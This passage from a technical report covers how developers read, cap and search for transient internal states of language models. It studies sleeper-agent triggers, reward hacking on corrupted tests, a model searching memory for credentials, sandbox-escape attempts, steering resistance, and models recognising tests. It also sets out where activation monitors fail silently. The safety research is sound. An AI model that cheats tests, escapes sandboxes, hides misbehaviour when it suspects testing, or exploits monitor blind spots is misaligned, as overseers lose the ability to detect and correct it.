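A fixed probe can also fail partway through a conversation. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and early on the average desperate activation minus the average calm one is (4, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) scores desperate tokens 4 points higher than calm ones on average. If the difference later becomes (−2, 3), the same probe scores desperate tokens 2 points lower on average. It then tends to flag calm tokens before desperate ones, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

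Examples from later in conversations may help. A probe with w = (1, 1) scores desperate tokens 4 points higher early on and 1 point higher later, so it works at both times. But if the later difference is (−4, 0), the exact opposite of the early one, no fixed linear probe can work, because any w that scores desperate tokens higher early on scores them lower by the same amount later. The monitor would then need a second measurement to identify which kind of context the model is in.

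The factuality probe's reading still reversed after the chakras conversation, even though the probe had been trained on opposite-day examples. Training on one kind of reversal may therefore not protect a probe against another. Such a failure is also easy to overlook, because the scores stay within their usual range and the monitor raises no alert.

### Features, descriptions and self-reports

Supervised probes are not the only way to read a state, and the alternatives fail in different ways:

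| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Labelled examples of a chosen state | States nobody chose, and contexts unlike the examples |
| SAE features | A trained dictionary and an interpretation of each feature | States that have no feature, or whose feature has a misleading label |
| Activation verbalizer | A second language model trained on the first one's activations | Anything its descriptions leave out or get wrong |
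| Asking the model | A question | States that affect the model but that it does not report |

SAE features don't require labelled examples, but someone still has to find the relevant feature before a monitor can use it. Sometimes that feature may not exist, which is one possible reason SAE features failed to show that Mythos 5 was representing its grader.

A verbalizer can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They also gave verbalizers to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. But the descriptions can include invented details, and the method takes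 a lot of compute because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes and writes a whole passage about a single activation. It is therefore better suited to selected moments in flagged transcripts than to every token of all traffic.

Ferrara's experiments with injected pain suggest that asking the model, the easiest method, can fail completely. The models almost never named the pain, but a probe on their activations at the point where they began their reports distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy, compared with 58–77% for a probe given only the altered text.

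Ferrara also showed that the models could learn to report the state. He trained a small set of additional weights on 80 tasks, keeping the text identical in every condition so that only the activations differed. In the four configurations he trained this way, the models named the injected emotion correctly on all 40 new tasks, but they could barely do this for states outside the training set. As with a supervised probe, someone therefore has to choose the states beforehand.

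One objection is that Ferrara usually switched the injection off before the model wrote its report. When he kept it on, at about the strength earlier researchers had used to change behaviour, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At two and a half times that strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself and in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else. The injection was therefore probably affecting all its judgements about emotion, not only those about itself.

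Removing the models' trained tendency to deny feelings did not help either. With one wording of the question, a version of Qwen2.5-7B without this tendency reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90–96% of trials, including those in which Ferrara had injected nothing. Unsteered copies did better when they read the answers written under strong pain steering, identifying pain in 15–79% of them, depending on the model.

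Pain may be an unusually hard case. Under strong steering, Qwen2.5-32B named fear in 15.8% of reports about itself and in none of its judgements of the neutral passage. The experiments show that a model's denial is poor evidence that no state is present. But they used injected states in fairly small open models, so a larger model might still be able to report a state that arose by itself.

### Reading a trigger before it appears

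All four methods use only what the model computes for the current text, so they may not detect a trigger learned in training until its cue appears.

Researchers have had more success when the cue is already in the prompt. Anthropic tested this on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a planted trigger appears. It built linear probes that classify prompts as safe or as likely to set off the bad behaviour, using a few generic training examples that required no special knowledge of the sleeper agents. Developers could use such a probe to stop a model as the trigger takes effect, but it doesn't show that a model with no trigger in its context is safe.

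One experiment with Qwen2.5-7B tried to detect conditional misalignment before its trigger appeared. The experimenter had fine-tuned the model on 10,000 chats meant to make it helpful and harmless, and the software had added a line to each chat saying that the model was Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. This line accidentally became a trigger. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time with the line and 2% without it. The original model gave none in either case, and two further training runs produced a similar gap.

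The experimenter then used a published verbalizer to describe the activations at the last token of the prompt and at the 8th and 32nd tokens of the answer, and had the descriptions scored blind on five scales, including harm, risk and attitude to rules. Without the line, the descriptions of the fine-tuned model were indistinguishable from those of the original. With the line, they portrayed a more person-like speaker but showed no clear change in harm, risk or attitude to rules.

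This null result is weak because almost none of the randomly chosen answers were misaligned. The experimenter therefore compared misaligned answers with acceptable ones, all written with the line present. By the eighth token, the descriptions of the two groups differed clearly, with AUCs of 0.81–0.84 on the scales for harm, risk and disregard for rules. The verbalizer could detect misalignment as it happened, but it did not predict it from the activations of an untriggered model. The model was also a poor test of a fully dormant trigger, because it occasionally misbehaved without the line.

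### False alarms when the state is rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the state is rare. Suppose the state occurs in one of every 100,000 transcripts, and a probe detects it 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. In 10 million transcripts:

- The state occurs in 100, and the probe flags 90 of them.
- The state is absent from 9,999,900, and the probe flags about 10,000 of them.

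Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of transcripts with the state, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

For half the alarms to be real, f would have to be about nine in a million. Confirming a rate that low would require testing about 330,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms.

The probe's own p does not account for how rare the state is. If half of the training examples contained the state, a score of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the state. If only one transcript in 100,000 contains it, the same score means odds of about 7 to 100,000. Adding ln(0.00001), or about −11.5, to the score corrects for this, so even a perfectly calibrated probe needs an uncorrected score of about 11.5 before the state is as likely as not.

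A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a language model reviews only the flagged transcripts, confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 45% of the remaining alarms are real. The reviewer reads about 0.1% of the traffic, so it can use thousands of times more compute per transcript than the probe.

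How well this works depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the probe and on how many cases the probe passes on:

| Arrangement | Real alarms from the probe | False alarms from the probe | Real alarms after review | False alarms after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer confirms 1% of false alarms | 90 | 10,000 | 81 | 100 |
| Reviewer confirms 20% of false alarms | 90 | 10,000 | 81 | 2,000 |
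| Looser probe with 99% detection and 1% false alarms, reviewer confirms 1% | 99 | 100,000 | 89 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, both stages raise false alarms on the same harmless transcripts, such as those where a user writes about despair, and only about 4% of the final alarms are real. Such shared errors are a reason to combine different kinds of monitor. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the errors of a probe and a separate text-reading classifier are more independent than those of two text-reading classifiers.

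A reviewer can only discard alarms, so it cannot recover a case that the probe missed. A developer may therefore still prefer a looser probe, as in the last row. It finds eight more real cases, but people have 1,000 false alarms to investigate instead of 100.

### What laboratories run in late 2026

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use activation probes on their models. The best accuracy figures come from systems that look for misuse. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, collects several of these figures. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier on users' messages and another on Claude's replies. In Anthropic's test, this system lowered the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

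In the newer system, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes only the exchanges it flags to a second stage, which combines a probe with a classifier that reads the text. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. That rate is low for users, but it would produce 5,000 false refusals in 10 million harmless queries, far more than the 100 real cases in the example above.

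Google DeepMind drew on work by Kramár and colleagues to put probes for detecting cyber misuse into the public versions of Gemini.

OpenAI's monitors also look for misbehaviour by the model itself, which is closer to detecting a transient state. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), activation classifiers run at every token the model writes. They pass possible problems to a series of more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

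The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof, and it is practical only if very few false alarms reach people.

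In August the monitoring covered all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also covered all use of the newer Astra model with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. This is far above Anthropic's 1%, probably because the investigators read long sequences of actions and not just single exchanges. The August account includes no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

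OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the company's layered internal system for detecting misalignment. Activation probes are layer 0. Above them are a model that reviews what the probes flag, an agent that investigates further, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the system. OpenAI also discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide. If training penalised a model whenever a probe raised an alarm, the model might learn to misbehave in ways the probe does not detect.

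OpenAI began deploying misalignment monitoring broadly with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This shows an improvement only if the monitor is equally sensitive to both models. When part of a monitor reads activations, developers have to check that part's sensitivity again for each model, because a probe fitted to one model's activations may not work on another's.

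## Limiting a state by changing activations

Once developers can read a state from a model's activations, they can try to limit it by editing those activations while the model runs, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. They can shift the activations at each token by the same amount (constant steering), remove a direction altogether, or shift a token's activations only when their projection onto a direction leaves a normal range (activation capping). In open models, capping has reduced harmful answers and reward hacking with little measured loss of ability. But a cap limits only one number inside the model, and pushing activations along a direction can have unexpected effects.

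### Three ways to change a projection

As before, d is a direction of length 1 and h · d is the projection of the activation h. Constant steering adds a fixed amount s of the direction. Removal, also called ablation, subtracts the whole projection. Capping adds only the amount by which the projection falls short of a lower limit τ:

constant steering: h → h + s d

removal: h → h − (h · d) d

capping: h → h + max(0, τ − h · d) d

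For an unwanted direction, such as one for cheating, the cap is an upper limit, and the last rule becomes h → h − max(0, h · d − τ) d.

Take the calm direction from the earlier toy example, d = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the normal range starts at τ = 2. The activation (3, 1) projects to 2.6, so capping does not change it. The activation (3, −1) projects to 1.0, which is 1.0 below τ. Capping adds 1.0 × d and gives (3.6, −0.2), which projects to 2.0.

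| Method | Projection of 2.6 (inside the range) becomes | Projection of 1.0 (outside the range) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant steering, s = 1 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 |
| Capping, τ = 2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Constant steering corrects the abnormal activation but also moves the normal one. Removing the direction leaves both outside the normal range, because a projection of zero is unusual here. This may be one reason removing a direction can damage a model, as it did in the Gemma blackmail study.

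### Choosing the layers and the threshold

Lu and colleagues developed capping to keep models near the default assistant persona. They set a lower limit on the activations' projection onto the Assistant Axis at every token. Capping a single layer did little, so they computed the axis at each layer and capped blocks of neighbouring layers, trying different positions and widths. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

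To set the threshold, the researchers collected 912,000 projections from answers that the models gave as themselves or in other roles, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability, and is roughly where the default assistant's average answer lies. Elsewhere in the paper they call the 1st percentile a stricter cap than the 25th, so they seem to count percentiles down from the Assistant end. If so, and if the assistant's answers spread evenly around their average, the cap changes about half of its ordinary answers at least slightly, which makes the "normal range" narrower than the name suggests.

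*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a threshold differently, by limiting the angle between an activation and a direction for coherent English. It records their cosine similarity while a model describes a concept and while it acts the concept out, then sets each layer's limit midway between the tails of the two distributions. This method needs examples of both the wanted and the unwanted state.

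### What capping did to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65–89% of the time across their three models, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without the character. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60%, according to the paper, though some summaries give a figure of about 50%.

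This reduction is relative, so with starting rates of 65–89%, the model would still give harmful answers to roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts, far more than when nobody asks it to play a character.

Lu and colleagues tested for losses in performance on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and added up the percentage changes. The best settings caused no overall loss, and some slightly improved individual scores. However, they chose these settings using the same prompts and benchmarks they report results on, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. The benchmarks also do not cover fiction or long agent tasks. Fiction is an obvious place to check for losses, because requests for a distinctive voice move models away from the Assistant end even when nothing is wrong.

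*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for constant steering. The developer limits how much ability the model may lose, finds the setting that changes the behaviour most within that limit, and fixes that setting before running the final tests. The developer cannot choose a new setting if the results are bad. The usable range of strengths depends on the behaviour, direction, layer and model, so a strength that is safe in one case may not be safe in another.

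Capped models could avoid harmful responses without refusing to engage. When a user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, the capped model still took the role but suggested legal alternatives or declined. When a user believed they were awakening the model, it discussed AI consciousness cautiously and no longer encouraged the delusion.

### Capping compared with constant steering

Anthropic calls capping a "light-touch" intervention and warns that constant steering could reduce a model's abilities. Constant steering towards the Assistant end made the models less harmful. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of cyberattacks when asked how to disrupt businesses. But Lu and colleagues did not report benchmark scores for constant steering, so their study doesn't show that capping preserves abilities better than constant steering does.

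Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared the methods directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. They also gave it the original problems to check its ability. They built a direction by contrasting passages in which the model was going to cheat with passages in which it declined to, and intervened at layer 35 on every token of its reasoning.

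| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Capping at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Capping at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Capping at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Constant steering, strength −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Constant steering, strength −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Constant steering along an optimised direction, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
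| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Both methods nearly eliminated cheating, and constant steering did at least as well as capping. Constant steering along a direction that the researchers had trained to make honest statements more likely gave the best result. Each figure comes from only 60 runs, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate loss of ability. For example, the unsteered model's 75% has a 90% confidence interval of 65% to 83%.

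The main argument for capping is therefore that it changes the activations less. Meek and colleagues noticed that the cheating signal was especially volatile just before the model cheated. A cap can cut off brief peaks without shifting the activations at the remaining tokens. If each edit carries a small risk of a side effect, fewer edits should cause fewer side effects over an 80,000-token session. This is plausible, but the ability scores do not yet show a benefit.

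Lower limits worked less well than upper ones in their tests. They built another direction from passages where the model referred to written rules against cheating, and used a lower limit to keep that signal present. The model still cheated in 10–22% of runs, compared with 3% when they added the direction constantly. Lu and colleagues got good results with a lower limit, so how well lower limits work probably depends on the direction and the task.

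Thresholds also do not transfer automatically. On 309 written tasks without coding, the researchers reused the original cheating direction after retuning its strength on 91 other examples. Cheating then fell from 42% to 28%. A direction trained for this kind of task reduced cheating to 6%, but the share of unusable answers rose from 4% to 11%.

### What a cap limits

A cap guarantees that, at the chosen layers and tokens, the activation's projection onto one direction stays on the permitted side of τ, but it doesn't constrain the rest of the activation. In the toy example, the activation (25.2, −16.4) is far from every other activation mentioned, yet the cap doesn't change it because its projection is 2.0. In a residual stream with 5,000 dimensions, a cap on one direction leaves the other 4,999 dimensions unconstrained.

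The guarantee also covers only the capped layers. Later layers add to the residual stream and can move the projection out of range again. In Qwen, the first 45 layers run without a cap, so the keys and values they store for later tokens can still carry information about the state.

Limiting a projection is therefore not the same as limiting behaviour. Some harmful answers remained after capping, and in a test by Ding and colleagues, steering restored a model's position on the Assistant Axis but not its assistant-like answers. Meek and colleagues argue that capping makes a model more predictable because it leaves a smaller region of activation space to understand. But a model can still misbehave inside that smaller region, and only behavioural tests can show how often it does.

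### When pushing along a direction misfires

Steering can also increase a behaviour, or reduce it for the wrong reason. Anthropic steered with an SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" in the session where an early version of Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials. Perhaps surprisingly, strengthening the feature suppressed the search. The model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

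Weakening the feature also suppressed the search, but the model did not refuse. It worked on the task by ordinary means and never considered searching the memory. A developer who counted only credential searches would judge both interventions successful, although one stops the user's task and the other lets it continue.

In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. The refusals appeared well before the text became incoherent, so general damage to the model does not explain them. Suppose a developer tested only no steering and strong steering, and found that strong steering eliminated the action. If the developer then halved the strength to protect the model's abilities, the action could become more likely than with no steering.

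Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so a small increase makes the action more salient, while a large one triggers something like guilt and makes the model refuse. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature all represent negative, agitated emotions, which fits this explanation, though the similarities are small. If the explanation is right, capping such a feature could remove a warning that would have stopped the model.

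Anthropic found that the same feature often had different causal effects at different stages of Mythos Preview's training, so developers would have to repeat their steering tests for each new version. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, so a direction with a reassuring label is not necessarily safe. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Meek and colleagues capped an emotion direction, so their results do not show whether a cap on "desperate" would help.

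### Models that recover from steering

A model may also counteract the intervention. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary things while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while strengthening an SAE feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still included an irrelevant reference to optics.

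Llama 3.3 70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and the new attempt was better in 3.8%. Four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

To find what contributes to recovery, the researchers compared the model's activations on correctly matched questions and answers with those on shuffled pairs, and identified 26 SAE features. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced the restart rate by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Removing random features that were similarly active did not reduce recovery, so the effect seems specific to this set. However, most restarts still happened without the 26 features, and some of the features seem to concern text structure more than mistakes.

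Reading the off-topic text is enough to prompt the model to restart its answer, without detecting the steering. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic beginnings of steered answers. The copy restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. The steered model restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about 50% of its corrections succeeded, so continued steering makes correction harder.

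An ordinary on-topic opening accounts for about half of the improvement in relevance seen after the restart. The steered model's text scored 8.7 for relevance without any opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own restart. The rest of the improvement could come from some internal resistance, or the model's own correction may simply be a more helpful text to continue from.

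Such recovery could protect a model against hostile steering, but it could also weaken steering that a developer uses for safety. The study did not test the second possibility. Its steering produced visibly irrelevant text, a detectable mistake that could prompt recovery. Steering toward a calmer or more assistant-like answer may not produce anything that looks like a mistake, so recovery may be less likely. Even so, a developer should measure an intervention's effect over the whole answer, because a model can respond to it at first and recover later.

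### Changing the context instead

Developers can often avoid these problems by changing what the model reads. Starting a new conversation ends a state that the context alone produced, but the model also loses useful information. Ding and colleagues found that when a model continued the same task, a long session's history made its tool calls more accurate, even though the history also shifted its persona. They attribute the benefit to the task information, not the persona shift.

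Replacing old messages with summaries keeps more of that information, but it did not reliably reduce drift, so it may preserve the state as well. The short reminder of the assistant's role worked on nearly all the models measured, and its effect did not detectably fade over the stretches tested.

Instructions at the start of a conversation may have less effect as the conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the instructions get a smaller share of the model's attention as more text is added. A short reminder repeated during the conversation should be less affected than one long instruction at the beginning.

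Written rules can still work well over long tasks, as they did in the cheating experiment. Meek and colleagues then added a sentence to the user's message saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule preventing this did not apply. Most of the rules' benefit disappeared. They conclude that steering is more robust than prompting, but they did not test the steered models with the same sentence.

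Telling a model to watch for mistakes also helps. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, its restart rate under steering rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

The evidence for calmer task framing and permission to give up is more indirect. Mythos Preview made 847 attempts to get output from a broken tool, and a clear way to report failure might have ended them much sooner. In the cheating experiment, researchers trained the optimised direction on statements such as "If this task is impossible, I should honestly submit", and it produced the highest rates of honest submission. But that result came from steering, and the same words in a prompt might have less effect.

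Researchers could test this directly with transcripts cut off just before a model cheats. They could remove a threat of shutdown in one version, offer an accepted way to report failure in another, and add a neutral sentence of the same length in a third. They would also need to include problems the model can solve, because permission to give up could make it stop too early.

### Training a more stable character

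Training could make a model less likely to enter the state, so developers would not have to intervene in every conversation. Lu and colleagues suggest steering models during training as one way to stabilise the assistant persona, but they did not test it.

Teaching a model to show the right behaviour may not make that behaviour succeed. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples in which an answer starts off-topic, admits the mistake and then corrects it. They trained only on the corrections, so that the model would not learn to go off-topic. With more of these examples, the model restarted its answer more often under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. The team tried only one training method. Steering the model during training, which they did not do, might have taught it to recover.

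More encouragingly, Anthropic found that directions for careful traits were more active in Mythos Preview after its training as an assistant than before, on the same transcripts, while emotion directions were mostly similar. This may help explain why the finished model took destructive actions somewhat less often, though it also cheated more.

The researchers could not trace these changes to particular internal features. They had more success searching the training data for phrases and commands from the bad behaviour, and in some cases found examples that had reinforced something very similar. Developers may therefore be able to prevent some failures by correcting specific training examples, even if they do not know how to make the model's character generally more stable.

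## Searching for the contexts that trigger a state

Ordinary tests usually miss a rare state, so developers can search for the contexts that trigger it. This finds failures sooner, but the contexts it finds are not a fair sample of ordinary use. A successful search shows that a context can trigger a behaviour, but gives little evidence of how often users will encounter that context.

Testing a model for a state can also disturb that state, because some models recognise that they are being tested. This recognition is itself a transient state that may change what they do.

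### Automated audits

In an automated audit, one model tests another. Anthropic released Petri, a widely used open tool for such audits, in October 2025. In *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, Mitchell (2026) reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, was taking over its development with version 3.0.

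An audit starts from a seed, a short instruction for the model that plays the auditor. One of Anthropic's seeds has the auditor set up the target, the model being tested, as a procurement assistant and try to get it to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. Another has the auditor send blank or placeholder messages and see what happens. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 built-in seeds.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes a loop that repeats each turn. The auditor reads the target's latest message and any tool calls, writes the next user message or an invented tool result, and hands control back to the target, which never sees the seed. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try a different message. When the conversation ends, a third model, the judge, scores the transcript against a fixed list of behaviours.

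For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations on each model, starting from about 2,100 seeds. Most investigations contained many conversations. The audit found at least one clear trigger. When the only way to do a task was to break out of the sandbox (the closed environment the model runs in), Mythos 5.1 sometimes tried to do so, but failed.

Anthropic mostly reports audit results as average scores on a ten-point scale, and averages are a poor way to spot a rare state. If one investigation in 4,100 scored 10 and all the others scored 1, the average would be 1.002. Finding such a state also requires reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

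An audit can only reach situations that a seed describes or the auditor generates. It also tends to miss states that take hours of real work to develop, because the auditor has to make up every file and error message, and these details easily contradict each other over a long session. To make the simulations more convincing, Anthropic gave its auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

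A newer add-on called Dish runs the target inside the actual software that a coding agent uses. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that this software supplies the system prompt and tools, so the auditor no longer writes them. The auditor mostly acts as a human user would, so the target has fewer invented details to notice.

### Trained investigator models

An auditor like Petri's is a general-purpose model following instructions. Another approach is to train a model specifically to find prompts that bring out a described behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has trained investigator models of this kind. The investigator receives a description of the behaviour and writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. Training then rewards the investigator for prompts that produce the behaviour and still read like something a person might write. In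 its simplest form, the reward for a prompt x is

R(x) = log P(behaviour given x) + λ log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the prompt, and λ sets how much plausibility counts. Without the second term, the investigator could end up producing gibberish that happens to work.

Rare behaviours make the first term hard to estimate. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 10,000 answers, 100 sampled answers will almost certainly contain no example, and the investigator cannot tell this prompt from a hopeless one. One remedy is to draw answers y from a helper model q that misbehaves often, then correct for the fact that the target would seldom have written them:

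P(behaviour given x) = average over y from q of [r(y) × p(y given x) / q(y given x)]

where r(y) is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, and p is the target's own probability for the answer. Suppose the helper writes a certain bad answer half the time and the target would write it with probability 0.00005. That answer gets a weight of 0.0001. If a small change to the prompt raises the target's probability to 0.0005, the weight rises tenfold, so the investigator learns that the change helped although the target has still never misbehaved in an ordinary run. Taking the average of the logarithm instead gives a lower bound on log P, which is steadier to train on. Transluce uses a bound of this sort and calls it a propensity bound.

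The calculation needs the target's token probabilities, so it suits open models and developers testing their own. The investigator also searches only for the behaviour in its description, and it may keep returning to the one family of prompts that works. Rewarding plausible prompts can also steer the investigator away from unusual triggers, such as the request to answer as a Python string that brought back misalignment in fine-tuned models.

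### Replaying real failures

Researchers can also search for these contexts by cutting a transcript short and sampling new continuations from that point, as Anthropic did in its study of destructive actions. The share of continuations that fail again estimates how likely the failure was at that point.

Cutting the same transcript in several places can also show where the risk came from. Suppose 3% of continuations started after step 40 fail, compared with 4% after step 50 and 60% after step 51. The first thing to examine is then whatever entered the context at step 51, perhaps an error message. Researchers can delete or reword it and run the continuations again.

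Replay rates are easy to misread because failures come disproportionately from risky contexts. Suppose a model fails half the time in 1,000 contexts and once in 1,000 runs in another 100,000. Running each context once gives about 600 failures, about 500 of them from the smaller group. If researchers replay those 600 transcripts, about 42% of the continuations fail, although the failure rate over all the contexts is only 0.6%. The 42% figure is still useful because it shows that failures are concentrated in particular contexts. If the risk were spread evenly, only about 0.6% of the replays would fail.

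Replay cannot discover a kind of failure that has not happened yet or that nobody noticed. It also becomes less faithful after the cut, when something has to stand in for the files, servers and people the model originally dealt with.

### Ranking logged contexts by their activations

A fourth kind of search could use the states described in this report. A developer would start with a large set of logged contexts and a direction such as "desperate" or the Assistant Axis, then sort the contexts by their projection onto that direction. The developer would then sample many continuations from the contexts at both extremes, along with some from the middle for comparison, and count how often the model misbehaves. This would produce a set of real contexts that trigger the state, with an estimated elicitation probability for each.

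Anthropic has done the first half of this procedure by running probes on training transcripts. For Mythos Preview, it also picked examples of one state from transcripts that were in the top 5% of a probe's readings and that the verbalizer flagged independently. Anthropic doesn't describe sampling new continuations from the top of the ranking in either case, so the full procedure is best treated as a proposal.

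Running the model only from flagged contexts could greatly reduce the number of runs needed to find a failure. In the earlier monitoring example, a probe flagged about 10,090 of 10 million transcripts, and 90 of those contained the state. If the model misbehaves half the time in that state, sampling one continuation from each flagged context would produce about 45 failures, or about one per 220 runs. Sampling from contexts at random would take about 200,000 runs per failure. The probe readings add little computation if the developer saved them when the model first processed the text.

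These figures assume a good probe. If the direction changes meaning late in a conversation, the ranking will be wrong for long sessions. The developer also has to guess which direction matters. In Mythos Preview, "peaceful" was high and "frustrated" was low before destructive actions, so someone who searched only the logs with the highest "desperate" readings could easily have missed those actions. Sampling from the middle of the ranking offers some protection, because it would show that failures also happen when the reading is normal.

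### Naturalness and cost

The four searches give up different things:

| Search | How natural the contexts are | Cost of a finding | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | Invented, though real tools and prompts help | High: a long conversation among several models, often with no result | Situations outside the seeds, slow-building states |
| Trained investigator | Plausible wording, but perhaps nothing a user would send | High at first for training, then low per prompt | Behaviours nobody described, odd-looking cues |
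| Replay | Real up to the cut | Low once a failure is in hand | Failures that have not yet occurred |
| Activation ranking (proposed) | Real | Low if the probe is good and the readings are saved | States that the chosen direction does not capture |

The resource estimates are rough, since the resources an audit needs depend on the models involved, and a poor probe could make activation ranking the most demanding of the four methods. The order also changes with the stage of development. A model that nobody has used yet has no logs, so its developer has to begin with invented contexts or transcripts from an older model.

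One search can build on the findings of another. If an audit produces a failure, a developer could replay the scenario many times, average the activations from just before the failure, and use that average to rank real logs. This would help show whether anything like the audit's invented scenario occurs in practice, which the audit alone can't establish.

### Recognising a test

In audits and tests run by investigators, a model can notice that it is being tested, so the results may not show how it behaves in real use. This is less of a problem with replay and logged contexts. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent real situations of that kind (quoted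 in Willison, 2025).

To look for unspoken awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed audit transcripts that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, then applied its verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns. A grader checked the verbalizer's descriptions for signs that the model thought it was being tested. It found awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly unspoken. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign of it.

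In one conversation, a customer of a fictional credit union asked to add a beneficiary to an account and hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model gently mentioned crisis lines, and in its reasoning it treated the customer as someone who might be in distress. But the verbalizer described the exchange as an AI safety test.

As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code. Only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed unspoken awareness of being tested, and the model never mentioned a test. This suggests that the verbalizer does not report test awareness indiscriminately. But the coding sessions were mostly routine, and Anthropic concedes that the model might suspect a test more often in real work with higher stakes.

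The model was especially likely to suspect a test when it faced shutdown, had great autonomy in a high-stakes setting, or came across evidence of something unethical during a harmless task. These are the scenarios in which a developer most wants a reliable answer. Suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Awareness in 7.6% of turns would then hide about one failure in 13 if it were equally common in every scenario, but it could hide a much larger share of failures in the scenarios where it is more common. However, Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on these scenarios and on others.

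### What happened when researchers suppressed the awareness

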